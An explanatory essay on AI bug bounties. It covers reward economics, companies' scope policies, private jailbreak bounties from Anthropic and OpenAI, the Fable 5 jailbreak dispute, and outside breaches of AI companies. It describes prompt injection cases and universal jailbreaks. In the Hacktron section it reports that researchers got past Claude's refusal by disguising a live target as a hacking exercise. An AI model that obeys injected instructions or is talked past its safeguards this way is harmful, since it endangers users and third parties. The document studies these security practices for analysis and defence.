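Duplicate reports reduce a researcher's expected earnings the most and late payment the least, although six months is a long wait for someone who pays her rent from bounties. Competition also limits what a company gains by raising its rewards, because higher rewards attract more researchers and make each of them less likely to be the first to report a flaw. The company still benefits, because it wants the flaw found and doesn't much care who finds it.

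Bonuses also create a trade-off between improving a report and submitting it first. A researcher with a working attack could spend another few days on the report to earn OpenAI's 15% quality bonus, but she should do so only if the chance that someone else reports the flaw in the meantime is below 1 − 1/1.15, or about 13%. For an obvious flaw in a popular product, sending a plain report immediately may be wiser.

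Her earnings can also fall far below the average. With a 5% chance of success each time, her chance of earning nothing from twenty searches is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 40 hours each, twenty searches take about five months of full-time work. This helps explain why many people do bounty work alongside a salaried job, and why they prefer techniques they can reuse. Anthropic's rules explicitly allow researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations, so one technique may earn several bounties.

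A researcher planning her month would be unwise to count on the advertised maximum reward. Punto Informatico reports that an exceptional flaw, such as one that lets an attacker read users' messages, could earn $100,000. But it also reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats, though the flaws may have differed in how easily an attacker could use them.

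Prices also matter to outsiders, because they help determine who looks for flaws. OpenAI listed $6,500 for a typical flaw in 2024. For a researcher with a 5% chance of earning that from a 40-hour search, the expected payment was $325, or about $8 an hour. Some people would search anyway, for practice, for reputation or because they like the product. Many experienced researchers would go elsewhere, so an absence of serious reports at that price would have been weak evidence of security.

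### What the company pays for

A bounty looks like a bargain to a company because it pays rewards only when someone finds a bug, while a penetration tester charges for the week either way. The company still has to read the reports people send.

Suppose Pellworth receives 300 reports a year and pays $500 for each of the ten that are valid, or $5,000 in total. If each report takes an hour to check and an engineer's hour costs $80, triage costs $24,000, nearly five times as much as the rewards. If the number of worthless reports then doubles, the rewards stay the same but triage rises to over $47,000. Anthropic tries to contain this cost by requiring researchers to validate their own findings, and it may close false or purely theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as "not applicable".

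Valid reports also create work. An engineer has to find the cause, change the code, check that the change breaks nothing, and sometimes look for the same mistake elsewhere. OpenAI pays extra for a good report because it makes this work easier. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could use it.

Repairs can fall far behind discoveries even when the reports are good. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of these findings and confirmed 94%. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 629, about 12%. The final share will probably be higher because some reports were recent. Anthropic also sent many of the reports without an outside check,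 so some may be false alarms. These weren't bounty reports, but a company that opens a bounty without giving its engineers time for repairs could also end up with a growing list of known, unfixed flaws, and might do better to hire another engineer first.

### How to read a programme's figures

Companies and platforms publish some figures about their bounties, which are easy to misread. OpenAI rewarded 209 submissions between April 2023 and late March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. That is about nine a month. The figure shows that outsiders were looking for flaws and that OpenAI was paying for some of what they found, but not how many reports OpenAI rejected, how serious the 209 were, or how many flaws remained.

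A rise in the number of valid reports is just as ambiguous, because the code may have got worse, or the company may have widened the program's scope, launched more products or raised its rewards. OpenAI's new rewards will probably bring in more valid reports in 2027, but that increase would not be a sign that its security had declined.

Averages can also mislead. In the first days of OpenAI's programme, its Bugcrowd page listed 14 flaws and an average payout of $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023). Most of the rewards were between $200 and $300, but a single payment of $6,500 raised the average. Someone who saw only the average would have overestimated the usual reward and probably the usual severity of the flaws.

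Response times measure how quickly a company reviews bug reports. Fortune reported that OpenAI was accepting or rejecting reports within about two hours. That is fast, but a customer stays exposed until the company fixes the flaw. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised repairs only "in a timely manner". The time from report to repair, broken down by severity, would be much more useful to a buyer than the time to a first reply.

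Researchers hate duplicate reports, but the number of them could be a programme's most informative figure. Suppose two groups search the same product independently, each finds 20 flaws, and ten of the flaws are the same. Each group found half of the other's flaws, which suggests that each found about half of all the flaws, for a total of 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together they have found 30, so about ten remain. If only two are the same, the estimate is 200, and more than 160 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It probably underestimates the number of flaws in software, because both groups find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. Still, if most new valid reports are duplicates, the current participants have probably found nearly all the flaws they can, and if hardly any are, many flaws probably remain to be found.

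## Which flaws in AI models will companies pay for?

Companies usually pay for a flaw in an AI model if it lets an attacker reach someone else's data or account. They are much less willing to pay when a model gives its user false or dangerous answers. A few large developers run separate bounties for the most dangerous answers, such as help with biological weapons, and most of these bounties are private.

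Pellworth's chatbot could fail in several of these ways. An invoice with planted instructions could make it reveal other tenants' phone numbers (prompt injection). A tenant could talk it into explaining how to forge a landlord's reference, although its developer trained it to refuse such requests (a jailbreak). It could also wrongly tell a tenant that her lease allows a dog (a hallucination). Pellworth's bounty would pay only for a report of the phone number leak.

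### Is a bad answer a security flaw?

Someone who judges flaws by their outcome would agree with Pellworth. The leak breaks a promise about tenants' data. The advice on forgery and the made-up dog clause are bad answers, but they gave nobody access to anything they shouldn't have.

The opposing view is that models fail in new ways, so companies need rules written for those failures. A programmer can find and correct the line of code that exposed a lease. When a chatbot explains forgery, there is no such line to correct, because the behaviour comes from patterns in its training data. The engineers who fix website bugs may not know how to fix this behaviour, and a researcher who discovers it may not know whether the company wants a report.

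Piao and colleagues compare AI models to spell-checkers, which favours judging flaws by outcome. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from improving the grammar of an abusive letter. Perhaps the only new thing about AI is that people expect companies to prevent more harm. The comparison works well for a request for a rude poem but less well for a request for help with a weapon, because a spell-checker can't supply knowledge that the writer lacks.

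### Companies' reasons for refusing

In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, the most common reason for excluding a flaw, given by eight companies, is that it has no demonstrable impact. Asana, which makes project-management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". A rule like this saves triage staff from reading hundreds of screenshots of silly chatbot replies, but it can also exclude real harm that a security team isn't used to measuring. Security teams can measure such harm roughly. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, staff rate a report by how likely the abuse is and how much it could harm users, including through loss of privacy or money.

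Seven companies said the model was behaving as expected. That is a weak reason on its own, because a company can expect a failure and still want to prevent it.

Five companies exclude results that nobody can reliably reproduce. Such results are hard to verify, because a chatbot may give a bad answer once and never again. OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems, which opened in March 2026, pays for a prompt injection that hijacks another person's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. But an attacker may not need that much reliability. If an injection works one time in five and a thousand agents read the web page that contains it, the attacker hijacks about 200 of them.

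The threshold is also hard to apply to borderline cases. Suppose, for illustration, that staff try each attack ten times and accept it if it works at least five times. An attack with a 40% chance of working on each try would pass about 37% of the time, so two researchers who report the same flaw could get different decisions.

Two companies, including OpenAI, argued that they can't directly fix flaws in a model, and OpenAI used this argument to exclude model problems from its security bounty. Retraining a large model is slow and may not remove the behaviour, but a company can often block a particular attack without changing the model by adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a classifier in about two weeks that blocks one reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier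 also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and someone may find a different technique. Adding a classifier is a worse repair than correcting a line of code, but a company still needs a report of the attack to do it.

Google has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is persuasive if the user has tricked a chatbot into insulting them, but a jailbreak that helps a user make a weapon could harm other people.

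### What 264 companies' policies cover

Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies, including the large model developers, to find out how common each position is. They took the companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine AI categories, and merged duplicates. They looked for each company's reporting rules on bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites list security contacts, and through web searches, then checked the company's own site.

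Of the companies studied, 40% had a bug bounty and 16% had an unpaid disclosure policy. Another 21 companies, about 8%, offered only a contact address or similar channel. The researchers could find no channel for the remaining 36%. That share was only 8% among model developers, but 68% among companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher then sorted the rest. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

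| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Doing things the user isn't authorised to do | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts fit the view that companies judge flaws by their outcome. When a policy described a flaw by the security property it breaks, the company almost always accepted it. Companies also readily accepted model extraction, which threatens their own assets, but mostly refused jailbreaks, which mainly threaten other people.

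These numbers are small, though. Prompt injection appears 14 times in a sample of 264 companies, so most companies stated no position on it. The counts also depend on wording. A company that excludes "jailbreaks" might still pay for one that exposed a customer's files, because it would treat the report as a data leak.

Only 33 bug bounty programs had public reward amounts for AI flaws. Twenty used the same pay scale for AI flaws as for other flaws. Of the thirteen with a separate scale, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one. The companies that paid less may have thought AI flaws were less harmful or easier to find.

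### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles. They called 46 companies proactive because they told researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of the 46 actively sought reports, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, and some of the nine published testing guides or separate severity ratings. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, added AI products or flaws to their existing rules with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

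The largest group, 115 companies, didn't mention AI, which doesn't necessarily mean they would refuse reports of AI flaws. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention AI flaws, yet its makers had fixed one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Another 49 of these companies used a platform whose reporting form lets researchers select an AI flaw, so a researcher could report one without knowing whether the company would consider it.

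The researchers labelled the remaining 103 companies restrictive, which is a little misleading because only seven of them explicitly refused reports of AI flaws. The other 96 had no channel for reporting anything, so their position is unknown.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents in a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists probably report embarrassing chatbot statements more readily than data leaks that companies quietly fixed. Bounties may also be the wrong remedy, because anyone can find a false answer in a few minutes, and a company that paid for each one would soon receive more reports than it could read. The researchers recommend that companies track these problems,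 but don't argue that companies should pay for reports of them.

The study's data end in August 2025, before three of the four largest changes it might have covered: Google's dedicated AI programme, OpenAI's public safety bounty and Anthropic's call for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It is therefore a better guide to the hundreds of smaller companies than to the leading developers, if the smaller companies' policies haven't changed much.

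### Paying for harm that isn't a break-in

The legal scholar Amit Elazari Bar On proposed a bounty for harmful algorithms in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Grotto and Dempsey made recommendations on disclosing flaws in machine learning systems in a 2021 working paper. That summer, Twitter released the code of the program that cropped photos in its users' feeds and ran a bounty on it, with a first prize of $3,500. Bogdan Kulynych won by showing that the program favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

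Twitter's contest avoided several of the difficulties with chatbots. Everyone could run the same code on the same photos and get the same result, and the harm fell on people other than the tester. Few other companies followed with bias bounties, although Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner gave researchers an example query for testing bias in its AI.

Companies' rules for AI flaws lagged behind the research. In 2018, Tripadvisor became the first company in the study to mention AI in its policy, but only to exclude it. Academics published an attack in 2016 that copied a model through its public interface, but no company in the study said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Asana was an exception, inviting reports of prompt injection in 2020.

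Google built its bounty rules around "abuse risks", features that work as designed but can do damage if someone misuses them. A technique for changing a restaurant's rating on Google Maps with undetected fake reviews qualifies, but a report that one restaurant has fake reviews doesn't. Google wants to keep reviews on Maps, so it looks for ways to stop people from exploiting them on a large scale.

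As of March 2025, Google's bug bounty covered hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account, the extraction of sensitive private data from a model's training set, and the theft of a confidential model's exact weights or architecture. It excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in the researcher's own session, and dangerous answers already available online. Anyone outside sanctioned territories could take part, using their own accounts, and rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337.

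The AI programme that replaced these rules in October 2025 pays more but sets similar limits on which flaws qualify. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, researchers had by then earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products, and the new programme covers unauthorised actions, data theft, help with phishing and model theft. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend).

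Whether Google pays for a prompt injection depends on what the injection does. Google treats one that only changes what the model says as a content problem and wants users to report it elsewhere. An injection that changes a victim's account or data can earn a reward, and Google also offers to pay for a doctored calendar entry that opens someone's shutters.

OpenAI's public safety bounty follows the same principle. It covers harmful actions by agents, ways to evade account bans, and model answers that reveal proprietary information about how the model reasons. It excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI's example is one that produces rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

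### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous requests. A technique that makes a chatbot answer every question could help an attacker with a whole project, whereas a single fact about a pathogen may be of little use. Developers pay for universal jailbreaks through separate bounties, usually with a fixed list of forbidden questions.

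Anthropic began with an invitation-only bounty on safeguards it hadn't yet released, offering up to $15,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the results for a prototype filter protecting its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, which the bounty didn't penalize, and cost too much to run, so customers would probably not have tolerated it.

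Anthropic then built a cheaper filter that refused only slightly more harmless requests than an unprotected model. In an automated test, the filter cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a model protected by the filter to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the contest. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

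Anthropic judged that only one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak. Another winner's jailbreak was borderline because they had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the technique to some questions. The company paid the four $55,000 in total, named them, and published a general account of which approaches had worked.

Anthropic's later bounties revealed less. In 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the continuing version. Accepted applicants get free access to the current model and filters, and can earn up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks reveal enough to qualify, "based on our sole criteria and discretion", and pays more for those that produce more detailed and accurate answers.

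Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, or to describe the questions, the filters or the models they tested. The terms also cover any other information about the programme, which seems to include how many hours a participant spent on unsuccessful attempts. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but it means outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for any account of how hard participants tried.

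OpenAI has run a similar series of bounties. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 for the first team to answer them with several prompts. Invited experts and accepted applicants could take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and all findings. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept these prizes. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required answers to only five questions, and limited testing to the model in the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool.

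In July 2026, OpenAI made the biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. That is still far below the about $172,000 that Pogorelec reports for the rarest ordinary security flaws. The announcement doesn't mention how many people took part in the earlier rounds or whether anyone won.

The table compares the bounties, using the companies' own descriptions of each programme.

| Bounty | Who could take part | Reported effort | Highest prize | Universal jailbreak |
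|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filter | Invited researchers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | $15,000 | None found |
| Anthropic, public contest, February 2025 | Anyone | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $20,000 | One found |
| Anthropic, continuing | Accepted applicants | Not given | $35,000 | Not given |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Invited experts and accepted applicants | Not given | $25,000 | Not given |
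| OpenAI, continuing since July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Not given | $50,000 | Not given |

The meaning of "universal" also varies between contests. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others. It would get answers to all five of five questions about 33% of the time, but to all ten of ten only about 11% of the time. OpenAI may therefore have made its prize easier to win by going from ten questions to five, unless the five were harder.

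### The dispute over Fable 5

Disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak led to the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the more restricted Mythos 5 but has stronger filters against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone.

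The government learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's filters. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated this as a plain failure, because Anthropic had presented the model as unable to help with cyberattacks and people bypassed the restriction within days.

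Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow. Before release, the company, government testers and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. A Techzine article about Katie Moussouris, a founder of the bug bounty business, described the technique as surprisingly simple. Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

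The researchers did get the model to do something its filters were meant to block, but the result may still have been of little use to a criminal, so both sides could be right about the facts. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to minimise the finding, but anybody with the report and access to other models could test its central claim that those models could do the same work. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had added its new classifier.

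Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to rate jailbreaks, and Anthropic published a draft scale in July, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

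A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets a 0, whatever the other answers are. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Getting a model to reveal it in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been a serious jailbreak, but doing so today gets a 0 because every security scanner already detects it. Reviewers can raise a rating if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

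The scale is useful because it gives companies that exclude jailbreaks for lack of measurable impact something to measure. However, one developer's poor safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak at another. If a rival's model will already help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 adds little danger. This is a fair way to estimate the extra danger from one jailbreak, but a bad way to decide whether a developer's filters work. If every developer relied on it, each could excuse its own failures by pointing to the others.

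Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers can use it to report flaws of the kind Amazon found, which a programme limited to universal jailbreaks in biology would not cover.

### How much does a failed search prove?

When a developer reports "no universal jailbreak found", the result depends on the search as well as the model. Anthropic's figures show how little a failed search can prove. In the public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If such jailbreaks turned up at random at that rate, a 3,000-hour search would find none about 44% of the time (e^(−3000/3700)). The earlier bounty's failure to find one is therefore poor evidence that the prototype was stronger than the filter that contest participants broke.

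Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the filters that Anthropic announced in 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is also weak evidence of improvement, because at the contest's rate they would have found none about 63% of the time anyway. The better evidence is that they found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any method Anthropic had evaluated, and that the new system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use.

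A rate estimated from one success is also unreliable, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. A failed search does set a rough upper limit. With no successes in 3,000 hours, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 1,000 hours, assuming that an attacker is as good as the average participant. A thousand hours of work would discourage a hobbyist but might not discourage a criminal group, since ten people working full-time would finish it in two and a half weeks.

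Some hours of effort are also more productive than others. Participants in the public contest averaged about eleven hours each, and many had probably never attacked this kind of filter before. Someone who spends three months attacking one can learn from each failure. The contest's first complete successes came on the sixth day, which may reflect such learning, the cash prizes that Anthropic added on the third day, or luck.

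The size of the reward affects who looks for jailbreaks. If finding one universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours, Anthropic's current maximum of $35,000 pays about $9 an hour, and OpenAI's $50,000 pays about $14. Experts who expect to be much faster than average may still find it worthwhile, and some people take part out of curiosity or concern. A government or criminal group that valued a jailbreak at a million dollars could afford to search for far longer.

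The public contest also differed from a real attack in ways that helped the participants. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have noticed repeated attempts and responded. But the contest was harder than a real attack in that participants needed answers to all eight questions. A real attacker might be missing only one piece of information, and a narrow jailbreak would be enough to get it.

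Comparisons are easier to interpret when the same people attack several models under the same conditions. FAR.AI, a research organisation, did this with four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A cost estimate is more informative than a simple pass because readers can compare it with what an attacker might spend.

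Open contests can provide similar comparisons if the organisers publish how many people attacked each model and for how long. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from several leading companies. An outside firm runs it, so participants don't have to rely on a single developer to set the questions and judge the answers.

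## What have outside researchers found in AI companies' infrastructure?

In July 2026, three security researchers broke into OpenAI's user forum, used it to take over an employee's ChatGPT account, and reached the company's internal code from there. They reported the break-in the same day, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Outsiders have also found an open database at DeepSeek and ways to steal access through OpenAI's coding tools. Often there is no visible sign that a bounty was involved.

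These flaws are easier to judge than jailbreaks because everyone agrees that strangers shouldn't be able to access a company's code. It is much harder to estimate how many similar flaws outsiders have missed, or found and kept to themselves.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

The researchers were Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a security start-up. They wrote the main account of the case, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), and signed it with both their names and usernames.

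The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used discussion program, and the company that makes Discourse hosts it. Members can log in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use this login to get into other OpenAI services, but they first had to break into the forum.

The researchers had looked at Discourse before and thought it was a hard target, so they examined the software it depends on. When a member uploads a photo in the format that iPhones use, Discourse passes it to another program, which decodes it with a library called libheif. The installed version of libheif had a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the server by uploading a specially made image.

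The library's developers had changed the faulty code in 2025 but hadn't documented the change as a security fix, so Debian, the operating system underneath the forum, kept supplying the old version. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked Hacktron's account against the official notices and found that the flaw entered the public catalogue on 19 May 2026. Debian didn't repair its package until 8 August. In the 67 days before the break-in, anyone who read the catalogue entry and checked Debian's version could have seen that it still had the flaw.

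Defenders could also easily miss the flaw. Cornelißen points out that libheif doesn't appear in Discourse's list of components because it came in with other software, so a scan of that list would not find it. A company could run such a scan every day, as a control in its SOC 2 report requires, and still have the flaw.

The researchers chose the target and the strategy, and used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the technical work. On 23 July, Claude Opus 4.8 found that the fix was missing, then wrote an attack that worked only with a standard memory protection switched off. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released the following evening, produced a working attack on a test machine in about three hours. It refused at first to attack what looked like somebody else's live server, so the researchers disguised their own test server as a hacking exercise.

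By 06:00 UTC on 25 July, the researchers controlled the forum. They then used a second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can connect to a user's account on GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its internal code.

The team sent its first report through Bugcrowd, the platform that runs OpenAI's bounty, between 08:00 and 10:00. It entered an employee's account only later, between 13:30 and 15:30, to show how serious the problem was. The researchers used the employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed change to the code). They then added this to their report, messaged friends at OpenAI, and stopped. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49, about 14 hours after the first report, that it had fixed its side.

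Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, places these events in June, but Hacktron's hour-by-hour timeline and Cornelißen's both place them in July.

### How much was exposed?

According to Deutscher, sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". If so, the researchers had reached the kind of research knowledge that RAND's 2026 security levels are meant to protect. The code could help a competitor train a better model even without the model weights, which are usually far too large to keep in a code repository.

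There is little reason to doubt that the researchers got in, because OpenAI fixed the login flaw, paid for the report and asked Hacktron to remove the link to the pull request. The evidence for what the code contained is weaker. The researchers say they avoided learning anything sensitive, so the description of the contents rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

A pull request only proposes a change to the code. The researchers showed that they could submit one as an employee, but an attacker would still have had to get malicious code past whatever review OpenAI requires. The attacker would not have needed that approval to read the code.

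According to rootxharsh and colleagues, any user or employee who logged into the forum could also have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. People connect those accounts to Slack, email and GitHub, so the damage from one stolen account would have depended on what its owner had connected.

Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that the login system was the more serious failure. An outdated image library should have compromised only OpenAI's forum, and it became a route to the company's code only because a login on a community site could be turned into a login to Codex. This seems right, because a company that depends on hundreds of outside components can't expect all of them to be free of flaws, but it can limit what an attacker gains from breaking one. Hacktron likewise stressed that any service with an OpenAI login, not just Discourse, would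 have given the same access.

### The forum was out of scope

On 1 September, OpenAI paid the bounty for the login flaw, which had been found through the forum break-in. OpenAI wrote in a comment that its programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

The exclusion is reasonable because the forum runs on Discourse's servers, and OpenAI can't give strangers permission to attack another company's machines. Discourse has its own bounty programme on HackerOne, and Hacktron reported the image flaw there on the same day. Discourse replied on Sunday, had a fix by Monday, and published a warning to its users on Tuesday. It also isolated its image processing from the rest of the system so that similar flaws would do less harm in future.

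But the exclusion left the connection between the two companies largely untested. Each had a bounty for its own part, while the most serious consequence came from combining a flaw in one company's systems with a flaw in the other's. A researcher who strictly followed OpenAI's rules would have stopped before attacking the forum. She might have found the login flaw another way, but it is hard to say how likely that was because, according to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI has not publicly described it.

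The Hacktron researchers may also have broken OpenAI's 2024 rule restricting testers to their own accounts, since they entered an employee's account. OpenAI paid them anyway, which was sensible because refusing to pay for such a serious finding would discourage others from reporting one. But a less confident researcher couldn't have counted on that leniency.

The programme therefore only partly worked as designed. Bugcrowd gave the researchers somewhere to send their report, OpenAI fixed its flaw within a day, and nobody published anything before the fix, all of which a disclosure programme is meant to achieve. But the flaw came to light because three people tested something the programme's rules excluded.

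### Was $6,500 too little?

Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI models, which *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) compares with the $6,500 bounty. According to Trent, the $3,000 covered Hacktron's whole campaign against software that uses libheif, including products from Slack, Meta and GitHub, so the OpenAI part cost less and was more profitable than the comparison makes it look.

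The researchers' wages matter more here than the cost of the models. If the three of them each worked ten hours a day from 23 to 25 July, they put in 90 hours, and the bounty would pay them about $39 an hour after subtracting the full $3,000. They had also spent a few months studying AI companies before that. Counting even a few weeks of this time lowers the rate to a few dollars an hour.

The $6,500 bounty looks low. A company has to pay enough that skilled people think its systems are worth their time, and $6,500 was the top of the range that OpenAI listed for a typical flaw in 2024. Few companies would call this flaw typical. Trent quotes another commentator's guess that a malicious buyer would have paid a thousand times as much, or $6.5 million. Nobody has tested that price, and a company doesn't have to match it, because most people who report flaws wouldn't sell them to criminals.

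OpenAI's defence that it paid only for its own half is a fair reading of the rules. It explains why the award left out the forum, but not why OpenAI valued a flaw that exposed employees' accounts at $6,500. Two months later, OpenAI raised its rewards to a maximum of about $172,000, Pogorelec reported. The Hacktron payment was too old to qualify for OpenAI's top-up for bounties from the previous 30 days.

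Hacktron also got publicity and a partnership with OpenAI out of the case. Newspapers covered it, which is valuable to a start-up that sells security testing. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron advertises the partnership on its site, in a banner above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*.

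The agreement covers the area that the bounty had left out. Contractors can ask a supplier such as Discourse for permission before a test, and OpenAI can show them how its login system works. Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced a project with another firm, Cathedral, whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses.

Such contracts make up for some of what a bounty can't do, but they leave researchers less independent. Hacktron chose OpenAI's forum as a target without asking anyone, while a contractor usually agrees on its targets with the client and may need the client's approval to publish. The public might therefore hear less about Hacktron's next discovery than it did about this one.

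### Other ways in

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese model developer DeepSeek was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Hacktron had a platform for reporting, but the Wiz researchers, according to Wired's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data* (2025), didn't know whom to tell, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Somebody closed the database within about half an hour, though the researchers had received no reply.

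The quick repair is less reassuring than it sounds, because closing an open database takes minutes once someone knows about it, and Wiz found this one so easily that others may well have found it first. DeepSeek had also just become famous that month, which is probably why Wiz was looking. A less prominent company could have left a similar database open for much longer.

Wiz reported another simple mistake in July 2025, at Base44, an app-building tool owned by the web company Wix. Many businesses used Base44 to make private apps for their staff. An outsider who knew an app's identification number, which wasn't secret, could register as a user and get in. Wix fixed the flaw within a day.

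Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that OpenAI's Codex inserted the name of a code branch (a separate working copy of a project) into a command without checking the name first. An attacker could hide instructions in the name and steal the token that gave Codex access to the user's GitHub account. BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025, and OpenAI had finished fixing it by 5 February 2026, 51 days later.

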